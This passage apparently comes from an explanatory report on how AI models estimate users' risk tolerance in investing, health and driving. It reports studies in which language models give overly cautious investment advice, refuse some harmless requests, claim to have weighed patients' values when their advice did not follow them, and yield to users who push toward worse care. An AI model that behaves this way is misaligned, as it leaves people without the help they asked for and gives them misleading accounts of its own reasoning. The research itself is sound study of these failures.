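Overestimating a client's risk tolerance costs her more than underestimating it by the same factor. If the adviser thinks the woman's γ is 2 instead of 4, Merton's rule gives a stock share of 77% and she loses 0.96% a year. If the adviser thinks it is 8, the rule gives 19% and she loses 0.24%. This is a reason for an assistant to lean toward caution when it is unsure whether γ is half or double its best guess.

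### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the client keeps the portfolio whatever happens, but a client with too much in stocks may sell after a crash and miss the recovery. Suppose the woman holds 64% in stocks, or $51,200, and the market falls by 35%. She loses about $17,900. If she sells and prices later return to their old level, the loss is permanent. With 39% in stocks, she might have kept her stocks and recovered everything. That loss equals about 55 years of the $324 annual loss.

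The expected cost depends on how likely she is to sell. Over 20 years, a crash sale of this size would need a little over a one-in-three chance of happening to cost as much, on average, as the annual losses. Guiso and colleagues found that newly fearful clients sold more of their risky assets after Lehman collapsed, so such sales are a real concern, though the study doesn't show how many clients sold because an adviser had misjudged them.

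The formula also leaves out risk capacity. If she needs the money for her mother's house, a loss could mean losing the house as well as part of her savings. Taxes and trading costs are missing too, and they increase each time a new answer leads the client to rebuild her portfolio. The formula also assumes the expected return and volatility are known. If stocks turn out to return much less than 5% over the safe rate, the best share to hold in stocks is lower for everyone, and an adviser could estimate γ perfectly and still recommend too much stock.

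### How human advisers compare

Human advisers also ask clients about risk, but seem to let the answers affect their advice less. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) reports that Foerster and others (2017) found that Canadian advisers responded mainly to clients' risk tolerance and age. But which adviser a client had explained one and a half times as much of the variation in portfolios as all the client's characteristics combined. Two clients with the same adviser could therefore hold similar portfolios despite different attitudes to risk.

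Rumpf and colleagues ran an experiment in Germany in 2015 with 424 independent financial advisers and 450 members of the public who knew the basics of investing. Each person read descriptions of five invented clients and recommended how much of each client's retirement savings to put in risky assets. Both groups recommended less for older and more risk-averse clients, and more for those with higher incomes. Participants who took more risk themselves also recommended more for the clients.

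When the researchers asked the professionals which facts were relevant, 75% selected the client's age, 71% income and 69% risk tolerance. Including a client's risk tolerance in the description lowered the recommended share of risky assets, even after the researchers controlled for the level of tolerance. Rumpf and colleagues suggest that mentioning it drew attention to the danger of losing money.

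In a 2026 follow-up by the same team, Bakshi and colleagues found that a language model was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as human advisers were. That is close to the ratio between taking an answer at face value and giving it the weight of 0.33 it should get under Kelley's estimate, though this may be a coincidence. Human advisers don't necessarily give answers the right weight, however. They may pay less attention to what clients say for poor reasons, such as a habit of recommending the same few portfolios to everyone, and their own tastes add error unrelated to the client.

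In a King's Business School working paper, *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), 190 private-bank advisers read descriptions of ten invented wealthy clients and chose one of seven portfolios for each, ranked from safest to riskiest. ChatGPT and Gemini did the same task. The advisers' average choice was 3.68, and the models' averages were between about 0.2 and 1.2 steps safer. Advisers who held more stocks themselves also had real clients who held more. Risk-tolerant clients choosing risk-tolerant advisers could partly explain this, but advisers with riskier portfolios were also more likely to choose the riskiest portfolios for the invented clients, who had not chosen their advisers.

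The published version covered nine language models. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reported that most of them were more cautious than the advisers and responded less to differences between clients. Some newer models, however, recommended more risk than the advisers did. Under the most cautious model's advice, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 in 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation. But a typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the human figure to £190,300, nearly closing the gap.

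The claim that this caution does little to reduce risk depends on the seven portfolios and the returns the researchers assumed for them. In the working paper, moving one step toward safety lowered the expected return by about 1 percentage point a year but ten-year volatility by only about 0.35 points. In the Merton example, an investor who moves 20 percentage points of her portfolio from stocks into savings gives up 1 point of expected return and lowers her volatility by 3.6 points, which a cautious client could reasonably accept. Final wealth alone also can't show whether advice suits someone, since the riskiest portfolio will usually have the highest expected value.

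The finding that models respond less to differences between clients seems to conflict with the audits, but the tasks were different. For the ten clients, each adviser or model had to judge how much risk the client wanted from detailed stories about the client's life and investments. In the audits, the client stated it. Models may therefore give too much weight to a plain statement about risk and too little to everything else, as Ross and Lo found.

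By the formula, a client with a γ of 4 would lose 1% a year only if her stock share were wrong by about 39 percentage points. A human adviser who charges 1% a year would have to correct an error that large, or help in other ways, to be worth the fee.

### Does AI advice help overall?

Even inaccurate advice can improve on what people do without it. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had 1,000 US adults write requests for advice about spending and investing, then simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's answers throughout their lives. Virtually everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Nearly all held stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and kept a smaller share of their money in stocks as they aged past 45. Most of the people surveyed would come closer to what economic theory recommends by following this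 advice than they did on their own.

The woman with $80,000 in savings and no stocks illustrates why. If her γ is 4 and she doesn't need the money soon, the formula implies that holding no stocks costs her 0.96% a year, or about $770. An assistant that recommended 14% or 64% in stocks would miss the best share by 25 points but still more than halve her loss. She would be worse off than with no stocks only if it recommended more than about 77%, twice the best share. So an assistant can be quite wrong about a client's risk tolerance and still help her, provided it doesn't recommend far too much in stocks and she doesn't sell in a crash.

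The simulated advice also had weaknesses. GPT-5.2 favored round numbers, recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss even for people with enough savings to avoid them, and let portfolios drift with the market instead of restoring the original balance. It also recommended a larger share of stocks to men than to women. Choukhmane and colleagues found that about two thirds of this gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The other third remained when they added a label such as "I am a man" to requests that did not reveal the writer's sex. By contrast, Fieberg and colleagues had found no evidence of gender discrimination. A client's sex may therefore affect the advice even when her request gives the model better evidence of what she wants.

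The simulation assumed that people do what the model recommends. *The Double-Edged Mind*, another SAFE working paper, looked at what people did in an online experiment with 374 participants and real payments. Some could use a chatbot, some a search engine, and some neither. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested, but *The Double-Edged Mind* also reports that chatbots strengthened people's tendency to seek confirmation of their existing beliefs. A client who feels bold after a lucky month could therefore come away from a chatbot conversation feeling bolder.

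The benefit also depends on what people ask. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily stock recommendations from several language models. The models recommended undiversified portfolios and chose stocks largely by how much media attention the companies received. These portfolios did not appear to earn significantly more than their risk predicted. Suppose the woman puts 39% of her money in stocks, the right share for her, but buys only a few such stocks, with a volatility of 25% instead of 18% and the same expected return. By the formula, the extra risk costs her about 0.9% a year, more than twice as much as holding a diversified fund with a stock share 25 points off.

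## What changes when the advice concerns health or physical safety?

A wrong estimate of a user's risk tolerance is harder to put right in health and physical safety than in investing, because she can sell stocks she regrets buying but can't undo an operation or a fall. The estimate is also easy to get wrong. The two standard ways of asking patients what a cure is worth often give different answers for the same person, and close relatives mispredict a patient's wishes about a third of the time. When a choice could endanger someone else, the user's own tolerance isn't enough to decide what to advise.

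### How much risk of death is a cure worth?

In the standard gamble, a patient chooses between living with a condition for certain and taking a treatment that will either cure her or kill her. The interviewer varies the odds until she finds the two options equally good. Full health counts as 1 and death as 0, so if *p* is the chance of a cure at that point:

Value of living with the condition = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

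On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, a patient who is indifferent between living with her condition and having a treatment that would cure it but carries a 5% risk of death values her condition at 0.95. Someone who would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to cure a stiff knee values life with the stiff knee at 0.999.

In the time trade-off, the patient says how many years of life she would give up to spend the rest in full health, with no gamble involved. In an example from *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, a person considers ten years with frequent headaches to be as good as seven without them, which gives the headaches a value of 0.7.

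Health economists use these values mostly to decide which treatments are worth paying for, so they need accurate averages. Balázs and Brodszky (2026), in *Do we agree on health state outcomes?*, reviewed 12 studies that compared the time trade-off with other methods. On average, the time trade-off gave values only 0.01 lower than the other methods that ask people to value their health directly. But the table shows how far apart one patient's two answers could be.

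| Patients' condition | Average, time trade-off | Average, standard gamble | Range containing about 95% of patients' differences (time trade-off minus gamble) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sight (2014) | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.15 to 0.21 |
| Short sight (2024) | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.21 to 0.21 |
| Epilepsy | 0.92 | 0.93 | −0.25 to 0.22 |
| Chronic lung disease | 0.80 | 0.86 | −0.30 to 0.18 |
| Psoriasis | 0.85 | 0.88 | −0.50 to 0.44 |

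A psoriasis patient at the low end of the last range might refuse any risk of death for a cure but be willing to give up half her remaining years for one. An assistant that asked only about the risk of death would conclude that her psoriasis hardly bothers her.

The gap also grows with the severity of the condition. In *A comparison of individual and collective decision making*, the standard gamble gave values 0.03 higher than the time trade-off overall, but 0.06 to 0.08 higher for the worst of three conditions. For that condition, people would accept a risk of death 6 to 8 percentage points smaller than their time trade-off answers imply. Practice and group discussion did not shrink the gap.

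Only one of the two methods involves risk, but the difference between a patient's answers doesn't measure her risk tolerance alone, because the time trade-off has distortions of its own. Suppose a patient's condition takes away a tenth of the value of each year, and each year is worth 5% less to her than the one before. She would then give up about 1.3 of her ten years, because the years she gives up are the last ones, which she values least. The time trade-off would therefore value her condition at 0.87 instead of 0.90. *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities* (Bleichrodt, 2002) argues that the usual explanation is incomplete, because people also depart from expected utility in ways that bias both methods.

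People don't seem to answer health questions carelessly just because the questions are hypothetical. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2026), in *Hypothetical Bias in the SG and TTO*, gave standard gamble and time trade-off questions to 498 Dutch students and 1,298 members of the American public, with and without payments designed to reward honest answers. The payments made no difference, whereas people in Holt and Laury's lotteries became more cautious when the prizes were real. But the illness was still imaginary even when honest answers were rewarded, so the experiment can't show how these people would choose in a surgeon's office. Baillon and colleagues also found that a default answer influenced the time trade-off but not the standard gamble, so an assistant that asks a user how many years of life she would give up for better health shouldn't suggest a number first.

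### The same odds in different words

People can make different medical choices when the same odds are worded differently. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered better odds of being alive after five years, but 10% of patients died during or soon after the operation, whereas nobody died during radiation. When the description gave the share of patients who survived each stage, 18% of people chose radiation, compared with 44% when it gave the share who died. The wording affected physicians as much as patients.

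A woman considering knee surgery might accept if told that 90 out of 100 such operations restore full movement, but decline if told that 10 out of 100 leave the joint worse. If her assistant chose the wording and then recorded her decision as evidence of her risk tolerance, it would partly be recording the effect of that wording. Always giving both numbers could reduce the problem, but any description of the risk could still influence her choice.

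### One decision, with no halfway option

An investment adviser who is unsure about a client's risk tolerance can recommend something in between, such as a 39% stock share, and small errors cost very little. Surgery offers no such compromise because the patient either has the operation or doesn't.

We can measure the harm from an error by giving a fully restored knee a value of 1 and a worse knee a value of 0. The value of physiotherapy is then the chance of success at which the woman would find surgery equally good. If that is 0.95 for her and the surgeon succeeds 90% of the time, she should choose physiotherapy. An assistant that estimates her value at 0.92 will still recommend physiotherapy, so its error does no harm. An assistant that estimates it at 0.85 will recommend surgery, and if she follows that advice she loses 0.05 in expected value, a twentieth of the difference between a worse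 knee and a fully restored one.

The closer the decision, the more precisely an assistant needs to estimate a patient's risk tolerance. If surgery succeeded 60% of the time, almost any estimate would lead to the same advice. At 94%, where the choice is close, even a very good estimate might lead to the wrong advice, though the mistake would matter little on average. That average doesn't help a patient who has a bad outcome, because she won't have later operations to make up for it.

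She can also usually still have the operation if physiotherapy doesn't help enough, but she can't undo the operation. This is a reason to try physiotherapy first that doesn't depend on her attitude to risk, and an assistant might find it before it needs to guess that attitude.

### What a medical choice reveals

Suppose the woman's knee begins to hurt at night. The value of physiotherapy to her falls from 0.95 to 0.8, and she agrees to the surgery she refused in spring. Her choice changed because her life without the operation would now be worse, not because she became more willing to take risks. An assistant that mistakenly raised its estimate of her risk tolerance might then give her bolder advice about the ridge, which she is now in worse shape to walk.

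A refusal is just as ambiguous. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026), a study of how language models respond to patients' stated wishes, treats risk tolerance as one of six separate things a patient might care about, including cost, the burden of treatment, and a preference for natural remedies. A patient who needs "a simple plan due to work and caregiving constraints" may turn down a complicated treatment without being cautious. She may also be afraid of the anesthetic, and that fear can pass once someone explains what will happen. If money is the obstacle, reassurance would not change her decision, but a cheaper clinic would.

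Users also often don't know the probabilities. An investor can look up a century of stock returns, but there are no such records for a 52-year-old with a weak knee walking a particular ridge alone in October. Suppose she decides to go because she thinks her chance of a fatal fall is 1 in 100,000, when it is 1 in 1,000. An assistant that infers her risk tolerance from the true figure will conclude that she tolerates a hundred times as much danger as she knowingly accepted.

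Even research on medical wishes often leaves the odds vague. In some of the scenarios discussed below, people learn only that recovery from a coma is "unlikely." One person may read that as one chance in five and another as one in a thousand, and their answers will differ even if they feel the same about risk.

### How well do relatives know what a patient wants?

An assistant that tries to guess a user's medical wishes is attempting what families already do. When a patient can't speak for herself, doctors usually ask a surrogate, either a relative or someone she has named, to make the choice she would have made. Researchers test surrogates by separately asking them and the patients about the same hypothetical scenarios.

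*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and those who had discussed the patient's wishes with her were no more accurate than those who had not. A more recent review of research relevant to dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, with studies ranging from 33% to 100%.

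As with digital twins, these figures mean little unless compared with a guess that ignores the individual. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports the answers of 200 pairs in enough detail to make that comparison. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of guessing, for every patient, the answer that most patients gave.

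| Choice after a stroke | Surrogates' accuracy | Same guess for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot, or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| A standard clinical trial, or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| A trial with an adaptive design, or the drug | 49% | 58% |

In every comparison, surrogates were less accurate than simply assuming each patient would choose what most patients chose. The comparison is a little unfair, since a surrogate doesn't know in advance what most patients will say, particularly about an unfamiliar kind of trial. Still, surrogates rarely spotted the patients who differed from the rest. They identified only one of the five who did not want the clot-dissolving drug and two of the 19 who wanted the procedure.

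Some of the errors may come from the surrogates' own attitudes to risk. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. A cautious husband may fully understand his wife's wishes and still be unable to take the risks with her life that she would take.

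There is surprisingly little evidence that talking about it beforehand helps. One study of 50 pairs in the dementia review found better predictions among those who had discussed the subject. But according to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations appear mainly to make partners less likely to say they don't know. Similarly, an assistant with a year of a user's chats could easily become more confident without becoming much more accurate.

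### Predicting a patient's wishes by computer

If surrogates mostly rely on what people in general want, a simple rule might do as well. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) presents a rule that uses no information about the patient herself. It predicts that she will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios, which were easier than most.

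Rid and Wendler proposed a fuller version, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, values and wishes in imaginary medical situations, then use a statistical model to estimate what a particular patient would most likely choose. The predictor is appealing because few people write down their wishes in advance, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that even those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises.

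The main objection to the statistical predictor is that it treats the patient as a member of a group. A devout 80-year-old may want what most devout 80-year-olds want, but she might reasonably expect her doctors to decide based on her own reasons. In response, Earp and others proposed a personalized predictor, a language model trained further on one patient's writing and records. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, its proponents' reply to critics, compares it to a digital psychological twin. The proponents describe it as not yet built, and argue that the objections are reasons to develop it carefully rather than abandon it.

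*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the personalized version as well and proposes a different use of AI. Results from digital twins give the doubters some support, since a model whose predictions stay close to the average person's answers is still open to the objection about groups.

Surrogates seem fairly open to using a predictor of the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported using one, though they wanted to decide how much weight to give it. They also worried that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care, or that it would be biased against minorities. The other five saw no use for one because they had tried to do what was best for the patient, regardless of what the patient would have chosen.

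Even a perfect record of a patient's past wishes may not show what the patient wants now. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Doctors may also fail to act on wishes that patients have stated outright. In one study described in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, the orders in the medical record matched what patients had said they wanted 30.2% of the time.

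The case for predicting a patient's wishes depends on the patient being unable to answer. The woman with the knee problem can answer, so an assistant that predicts her wishes from her chats accepts the weaknesses of a surrogate when it could ask her instead.

### Do models listen when a patient states her tolerance?

Asking users about their risk tolerance helps only if their answers affect the advice sensibly. Basu gave four language models a cancer case and a chest discomfort case, both based on real patients' notes. Each case was presented either without a stated preference or with one of twelve preferences, such as "I'm willing to take higher risks for a chance at better outcomes." The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

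Statements about risk changed the ratings by about 1.2 points on average, more than any other kind of statement. But with no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as what a patient said about risk. A cautious patient using GPT-5.2 could get a recommendation about as aggressive as the one Claude gave a patient who stated no preference.

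The models always reported that they had taken the patient's values into account. For eight of the statements, Basu had decided in advance which way the advice should move. GPT-5.2 and Claude each moved that way for six, and Gemini for five. A patient could not tell from the reply whether the recommendation reflected her wishes or just mentioned them.

This was a pilot with two cases and one reply per prompt, and the models graded their own advice. It can't show whether a shift of 1.2 points is too large or too small. Investing at least has a formula for how much a given γ should change the stock share, but there is no such formula for how much more aggressive a treatment should be for a patient who likes risk.

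### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Automated cars offer a way to test whether people want things done for them the way they do those things themselves. If they do, an assistant could learn from a user's behavior how much physical danger to recommend.

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a simulated route. In a later session, the students rode as passengers in cars with four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive style and a defensive style. The researchers disguised each student's own style with new scenery and slightly smoothed steering. They scored each style on features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

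On the whole, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. For each driving task, at least 80% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but about half or more failed to recognize their real one. The style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which correlated at only 0.40 with how they had actually driven. So a student who asked a car to "drive like me" would probably not have liked an exact copy of their driving.

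A study of fifteen students in front of a classroom projector is weak evidence for a general rule, but later studies had roughly similar results. *Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023) gave 103 French-speaking drivers written scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic. The drivers wanted the automated car to go slightly slower than they would drive themselves. The gap nearly vanished among those who trusted automated cars most, so it probably reflects doubts about the machine as well as a dislike of speed. In another simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), some people preferred a style like their own, but most preferred a passive one that adapted to oncoming traffic.

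People may accept more danger when they are driving, because they feel in control. They could also accept more danger when relying on their own judgment than when following an assistant's advice. A woman who has scrambled along exposed ridges for years, judging each step herself, has not shown that she wants an assistant to recommend a ridge that it has no firsthand knowledge of.

A car can instead learn from the moments when its driver overrides it. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) tested such a system with 43 people in a simulator. Whenever a driver pressed a pedal, the system changed its planned speed for that stretch of road to roughly the midpoint between its plan and the driver's speed. It went only halfway because people tend to react late and then overcorrect. Over repeated drives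 on the same route, satisfaction rose and drivers intervened less often.

The system learned each place separately because earlier research had found that drivers correct the car in particular curves but not in similar ones. This fits the weak link between people's tolerance for different kinds of risk. It also suggests that an assistant would do better to remember that a user turned down one exposed path than to label her "cautious."

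### When the safe answer depends on the user

For many safety questions, the assistant needs to know the user's circumstances far more than her risk tolerance. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) tests models with questions that are safe to answer for most people but dangerous to answer for some. For example, someone curious about survival and someone with anorexia might both ask how long a person can go without eating. The test pairs 1,507 such requests with profiles that mention a medical condition or a criminal record, and includes 429 requests from users for whom the answer is harmless. A model passes if it refuses the first group and answers the second.

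The 18 models refused an average of 18.6% of the dangerous requests, even though the prompt included the user's profile. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%, but it also refused about 30% of the harmless requests. GPT-4o-mini refused only 7.4% of the dangerous requests and 8% of the harmless ones. Having the models reason about the user before answering improved the results.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. The scoring is also debatable, because it counts only outright refusals as successes. A pregnant user who asks to buy beer may be buying it for guests, but a reply that asked or warned her and then placed the order would count as a failure. Still, the test shows that a model can be given the decisive fact and not use it, which is a different problem from lacking the fact.

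An assistant could also make the opposite mistake and let a fact about the user weaken a warning she needs. It might remember from conversations about stock funds that the woman enjoys risk, and then mention the loose rock on the ridge only briefly or not at all. None of the studies discussed here tested for this. Basu came closest, but put the patient's statement in the same prompt as the case and scored the treatment, not the warnings. A direct test would ask a model the same questions about drug combinations, chest pain and mountain routes, with and without a stored note that the user is a risk-taker, and count the warnings it omits when the note is present.

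Even an accurate note about her risk tolerance should not change which facts the assistant tells her, because a warning is about how she perceives the risk, not how much risk she will accept. A bold walker needs to hear about the loose rock as much as a timid one does, and perhaps more, since she is more likely to go.

### Risks to other people

Suppose the woman decides to take her nine-year-old niece along the ridge. She has accepted the danger for herself, but her agreement doesn't cover the child, who can't judge it. The assistant should ignore what it knows about the woman's risk tolerance and advise her as it would any adult in charge of a child. If she invites a friend instead, he can decide for himself, as long as someone tells him about the loose rock.

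Driving is harder because the people at risk include strangers who can't be asked. The system that Schwager and colleagues tested normally keeps to the speed limit, but drivers can set it a few kilometers an hour faster on a straight road, and the learning version copies such settings directly. If a driver regularly chose to go 5 km/h over the limit, the car would learn to do so automatically. He may be more satisfied, but pedestrians along the route would bear part of the added risk. Delmas and colleagues told their drivers to assume that they wouldn't be penalized for speeding. That is a sensible way to find out what drivers want, but a car's designers can't treat those preferences as permission to let the car speed.

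Caring for someone else falls between these cases. If a man asks how to treat his elderly father's infection, the father's risk tolerance is what counts, so the assistant shouldn't rely on the son's profile. Models may not make this distinction. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), the user was either the patient or a caregiver, and sometimes preferred a worse form of care. By the fifth turn, this preference had raised the rate at which models switched toward the worse care from 14.5% to 45.3% for patients and from 15.2% to 44.7% for caregivers.

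A patient has the right to choose worse care for herself, though the model should still tell her it is worse. A caregiver has much less right to make that choice for someone else, yet the models yielded to patients and caregivers almost equally. An assistant that has stored a caregiver's risk tolerance could add to the problem by applying it, without saying so, to a patient it has never spoken to.

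## How can an assistant reduce the error?

An assistant can reduce the random error in its estimate by averaging several answers, choosing its questions well and checking any answer that differs from an earlier one. In a scripted test, one clarifying question removed almost all of the unwanted change in investment advice. Warning the models that people's answers are unreliable was much less effective, and led them to recommend stocks to clients who had refused all risk.

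### Asking more than once

Random errors partly cancel when an assistant averages several answers. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* questions that each have a reliability of ρ:

Reliability of the average = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The risk question in the Survey of Consumer Finances had a reliability of 0.47. Bakshi and colleagues point out that averaging the answers to three such questions would raise the reliability to 0.73 (1.41 / 1.94). Averaging keeps the 47 parts of real variance from the earlier breakdown but cuts the 53 parts of error to a third, or about 18. The real variance is then 47 parts out of 65, or roughly 0.73.

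| Number of questions | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

Going from one question to three helps more than going from three to ten. Asking three questions also lets the assistant give more weight to the user's own answers. By Kelley's estimate, a single answer should get only a third of the weight, but the average of three should get about 60%. A woman who is more willing to take risks than others of her age and income would then get advice closer to what she wants.

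The formula applies only to parallel questions, which measure the same attitude equally well and have unrelated errors. Questions asked on the same day may not qualify, because the user's mood that day could affect all her answers alike. If mood accounted for 20 of the 53 parts of error, three questions would give a reliability of only 0.60, and no number of questions that day could raise it above 0.70. Asking on different days would average out the moods too, so Bakshi and colleagues suggest keeping a returning client's earlier answers and using their average.

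Questions about particular investments are unlikely to be parallel either. Bakshi and colleagues gave the models three more answers from each of the 171 people in the Basel–Berlin retest, on how likely they were to invest 10% of their income in a growth fund, 5% in a conservative stock and 10% in government bonds. A cautious person might say no to the fund and yes to the bonds, so a simple average of the three answers would hide her caution. Her answers also depend on whether she knows what a government bond is and can spare a tenth of her income.

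These answers reduced the average swing by 1.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model, but they also made the advice more alike from person to person. An adviser who recommended 40% in stocks to everyone would have no swing, but would also ignore what each client wanted. Bakshi and colleagues therefore divided the swing by how much the advice varied between people. For six of the seven models, they detected no change in this ratio. The extra answers also lowered the average recommended stock share by about 6 to 12 percentage points. Questions designed to be parallel might work better, but the researchers did not test them.

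### Choosing the most informative question

A fixed list of lotteries wastes questions. If someone has just turned down a good gamble, her refusal of a worse one adds almost no information about her risk tolerance. An adaptive method uses her earlier answers to choose the next question.

Suppose an assistant thinks the woman's γ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 5. It can ask her to choose between a sure amount and the earlier gamble, an even chance of ending with $50,000 or $100,000. The table shows how likely she would be to take the gamble, again using the logit formula with *d* = $4,000.

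| Sure amount | If γ is 1 | If γ is 2 | If γ is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55,000 | 98% | 95% | 71% |
| $64,000 | 84% | 66% | 21% |
| $75,000 | 25% | 11% | 2% |

At $55,000 she will probably gamble whatever her γ is, and at $75,000 she will probably take the money. Her choice depends most on γ at $64,000, so that is the best of the three questions.

Suppose she takes the $64,000. The chance of her doing so is 16% if her γ is 1, 34% if it is 2 and 79% if it is 5. The assistant multiplies its probability for each γ by the matching figure, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The new probabilities are 12% for a γ of 1, 26% for 2 and 62% for 5. The assistant uses them to choose its next question.

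Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues explain in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (2019) why such a method should allow for mistakes. A simpler method would narrow the range of possible values after each answer, and might now rule out γ values of 1 and 2. If the woman had misread the question, her later answers could not restore them. With the method in the example, a γ of 1 is still possible, and more answers that fit it would make it likely again.

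*Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences* (Toubia, Johnson and colleagues) compared adaptive questions with fixed price lists. People online first named the most they would pay for each of eight gambles, whose average payoffs ranged from $15 to $80. One group then answered 16 adaptive questions, while another filled in three price lists with 35 rows in total. Both tasks took about three minutes. The adaptive questions predicted the prices each person had named with a median error of $8.40, compared with $12.83 for the lists.

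Part of that gain probably came from the difference in statistical methods. Toubia and colleagues estimated everyone's preferences together for the adaptive group, which pulls unusual results toward the average. For the other group, they estimated each person's preferences from that person's price lists alone. They used the same method for both groups in a similar comparison on patience, in which people chose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. In that comparison, the adaptive questions predicted no better than the lists, but took 2.4 minutes instead of 4.0.

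Chapman and colleagues' version of the method seems to do better. According to *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, its estimates were about twice as accurate in simulations as those from established methods. In a survey of 2,000 Americans, they were also more accurate, more stable over time and faster to collect.

An adaptive method also needs sensible starting assumptions. Chapman and colleagues found that 52% of Americans were loss tolerant, meaning that they would accept some gambles that lose money on average. The average in eight earlier laboratory studies was 22%. An assistant that started from the laboratory results would assume that most users dislike losses, and might need several answers from a user to correct that assumption.

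Some people may also treat the questions as arithmetic problems. Toubia and colleagues describe a study of MBA students in which some seemed to have calculated the average payoff of each gamble. Their answers may reflect their training more than how they would feel if they lost the money.

An assistant would still learn little about the woman's attitude to surgery from better lottery questions, but it can apply the same principle directly to the knee operation. It only needs to know whether a 90% chance of success is enough for her, not her γ. Asking whether she would accept the operation at 85%, 90% and 95% would therefore be more useful than asking about dozens of gambles.

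### Showing what could happen

People may answer more consistently if they can see the possible outcomes of each option. Suppose the woman is choosing between 30% and 60% in stocks, with the same 5% excess return and 18% volatility as before. If returns follow a bell curve, either portfolio has about a 39% chance of doing worse than a savings account over a year. But she has a 1-in-20 chance of ending up at least $5,900 behind the savings account with the first portfolio, and at least $11,800 behind with the second. If an assistant told her only the chance of falling behind, she wouldn't see this important difference.

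An assistant could also let her try the options before she chooses. Caferra and colleagues tested this in their dice experiment, which they modeled on one by Charness and others (2023). In each of the 24 practice rounds, the students rolled a 20-sided die and wrote down what they would have earned. They had to use set choices in half the rounds and could choose freely in the rest.

In Charness's experiment, people tended to choose riskier gambles after practice. The students in Bari were more cautious to begin with. Their choices didn't shift systematically in three of the four tasks, and the change in the fourth was only marginally significant. Practice therefore doesn't seem to make people reliably bolder or more cautious, although many individual students changed their choices.

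Those changes could mean that the students had learned how much risk they wanted. The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people discover their preferences through practice and feedback. If the students did, an assistant should trust their later choices more. But a student might also have become cautious after a few unlucky rolls. Caferra and colleagues recorded both choices in a single session, so the experiment can't show whether the new choices lasted beyond it.

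A small sample of outcomes can also mislead. If the woman sampled 24 possible years for her portfolio, there is a 29% chance that she would never see the one-in-twenty bad year, and she could conclude that stocks are safer than they are. The assistant should also show her the full range of outcomes. This can correct her perception of the risk, even if it doesn't make her tolerance steadier.

### How often to ask

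If an assistant rarely asks about risk, it will miss real changes in the user's attitude. If it asks often, her answers may follow the latest market news. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, built a mathematical model of this trade-off. In the model, a client's stated γ depends on her true γ and on how stocks have done since the adviser last asked:

Stated γ = true γ × e^(−β × average monthly surprise)

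The surprise is the return on stocks minus the return one would normally expect, and β measures how strongly it affects her answer. Suppose her true γ is 4 and β is 4. If one month has passed since the last question and stocks beat expectations by 3 percentage points in that month, she will state a γ of about 3.5. If four months have passed, and stocks beat expectations by 3 points in one of them and met expectations in the other three, the average surprise is 0.75 points and she will state a γ of about 3.9.

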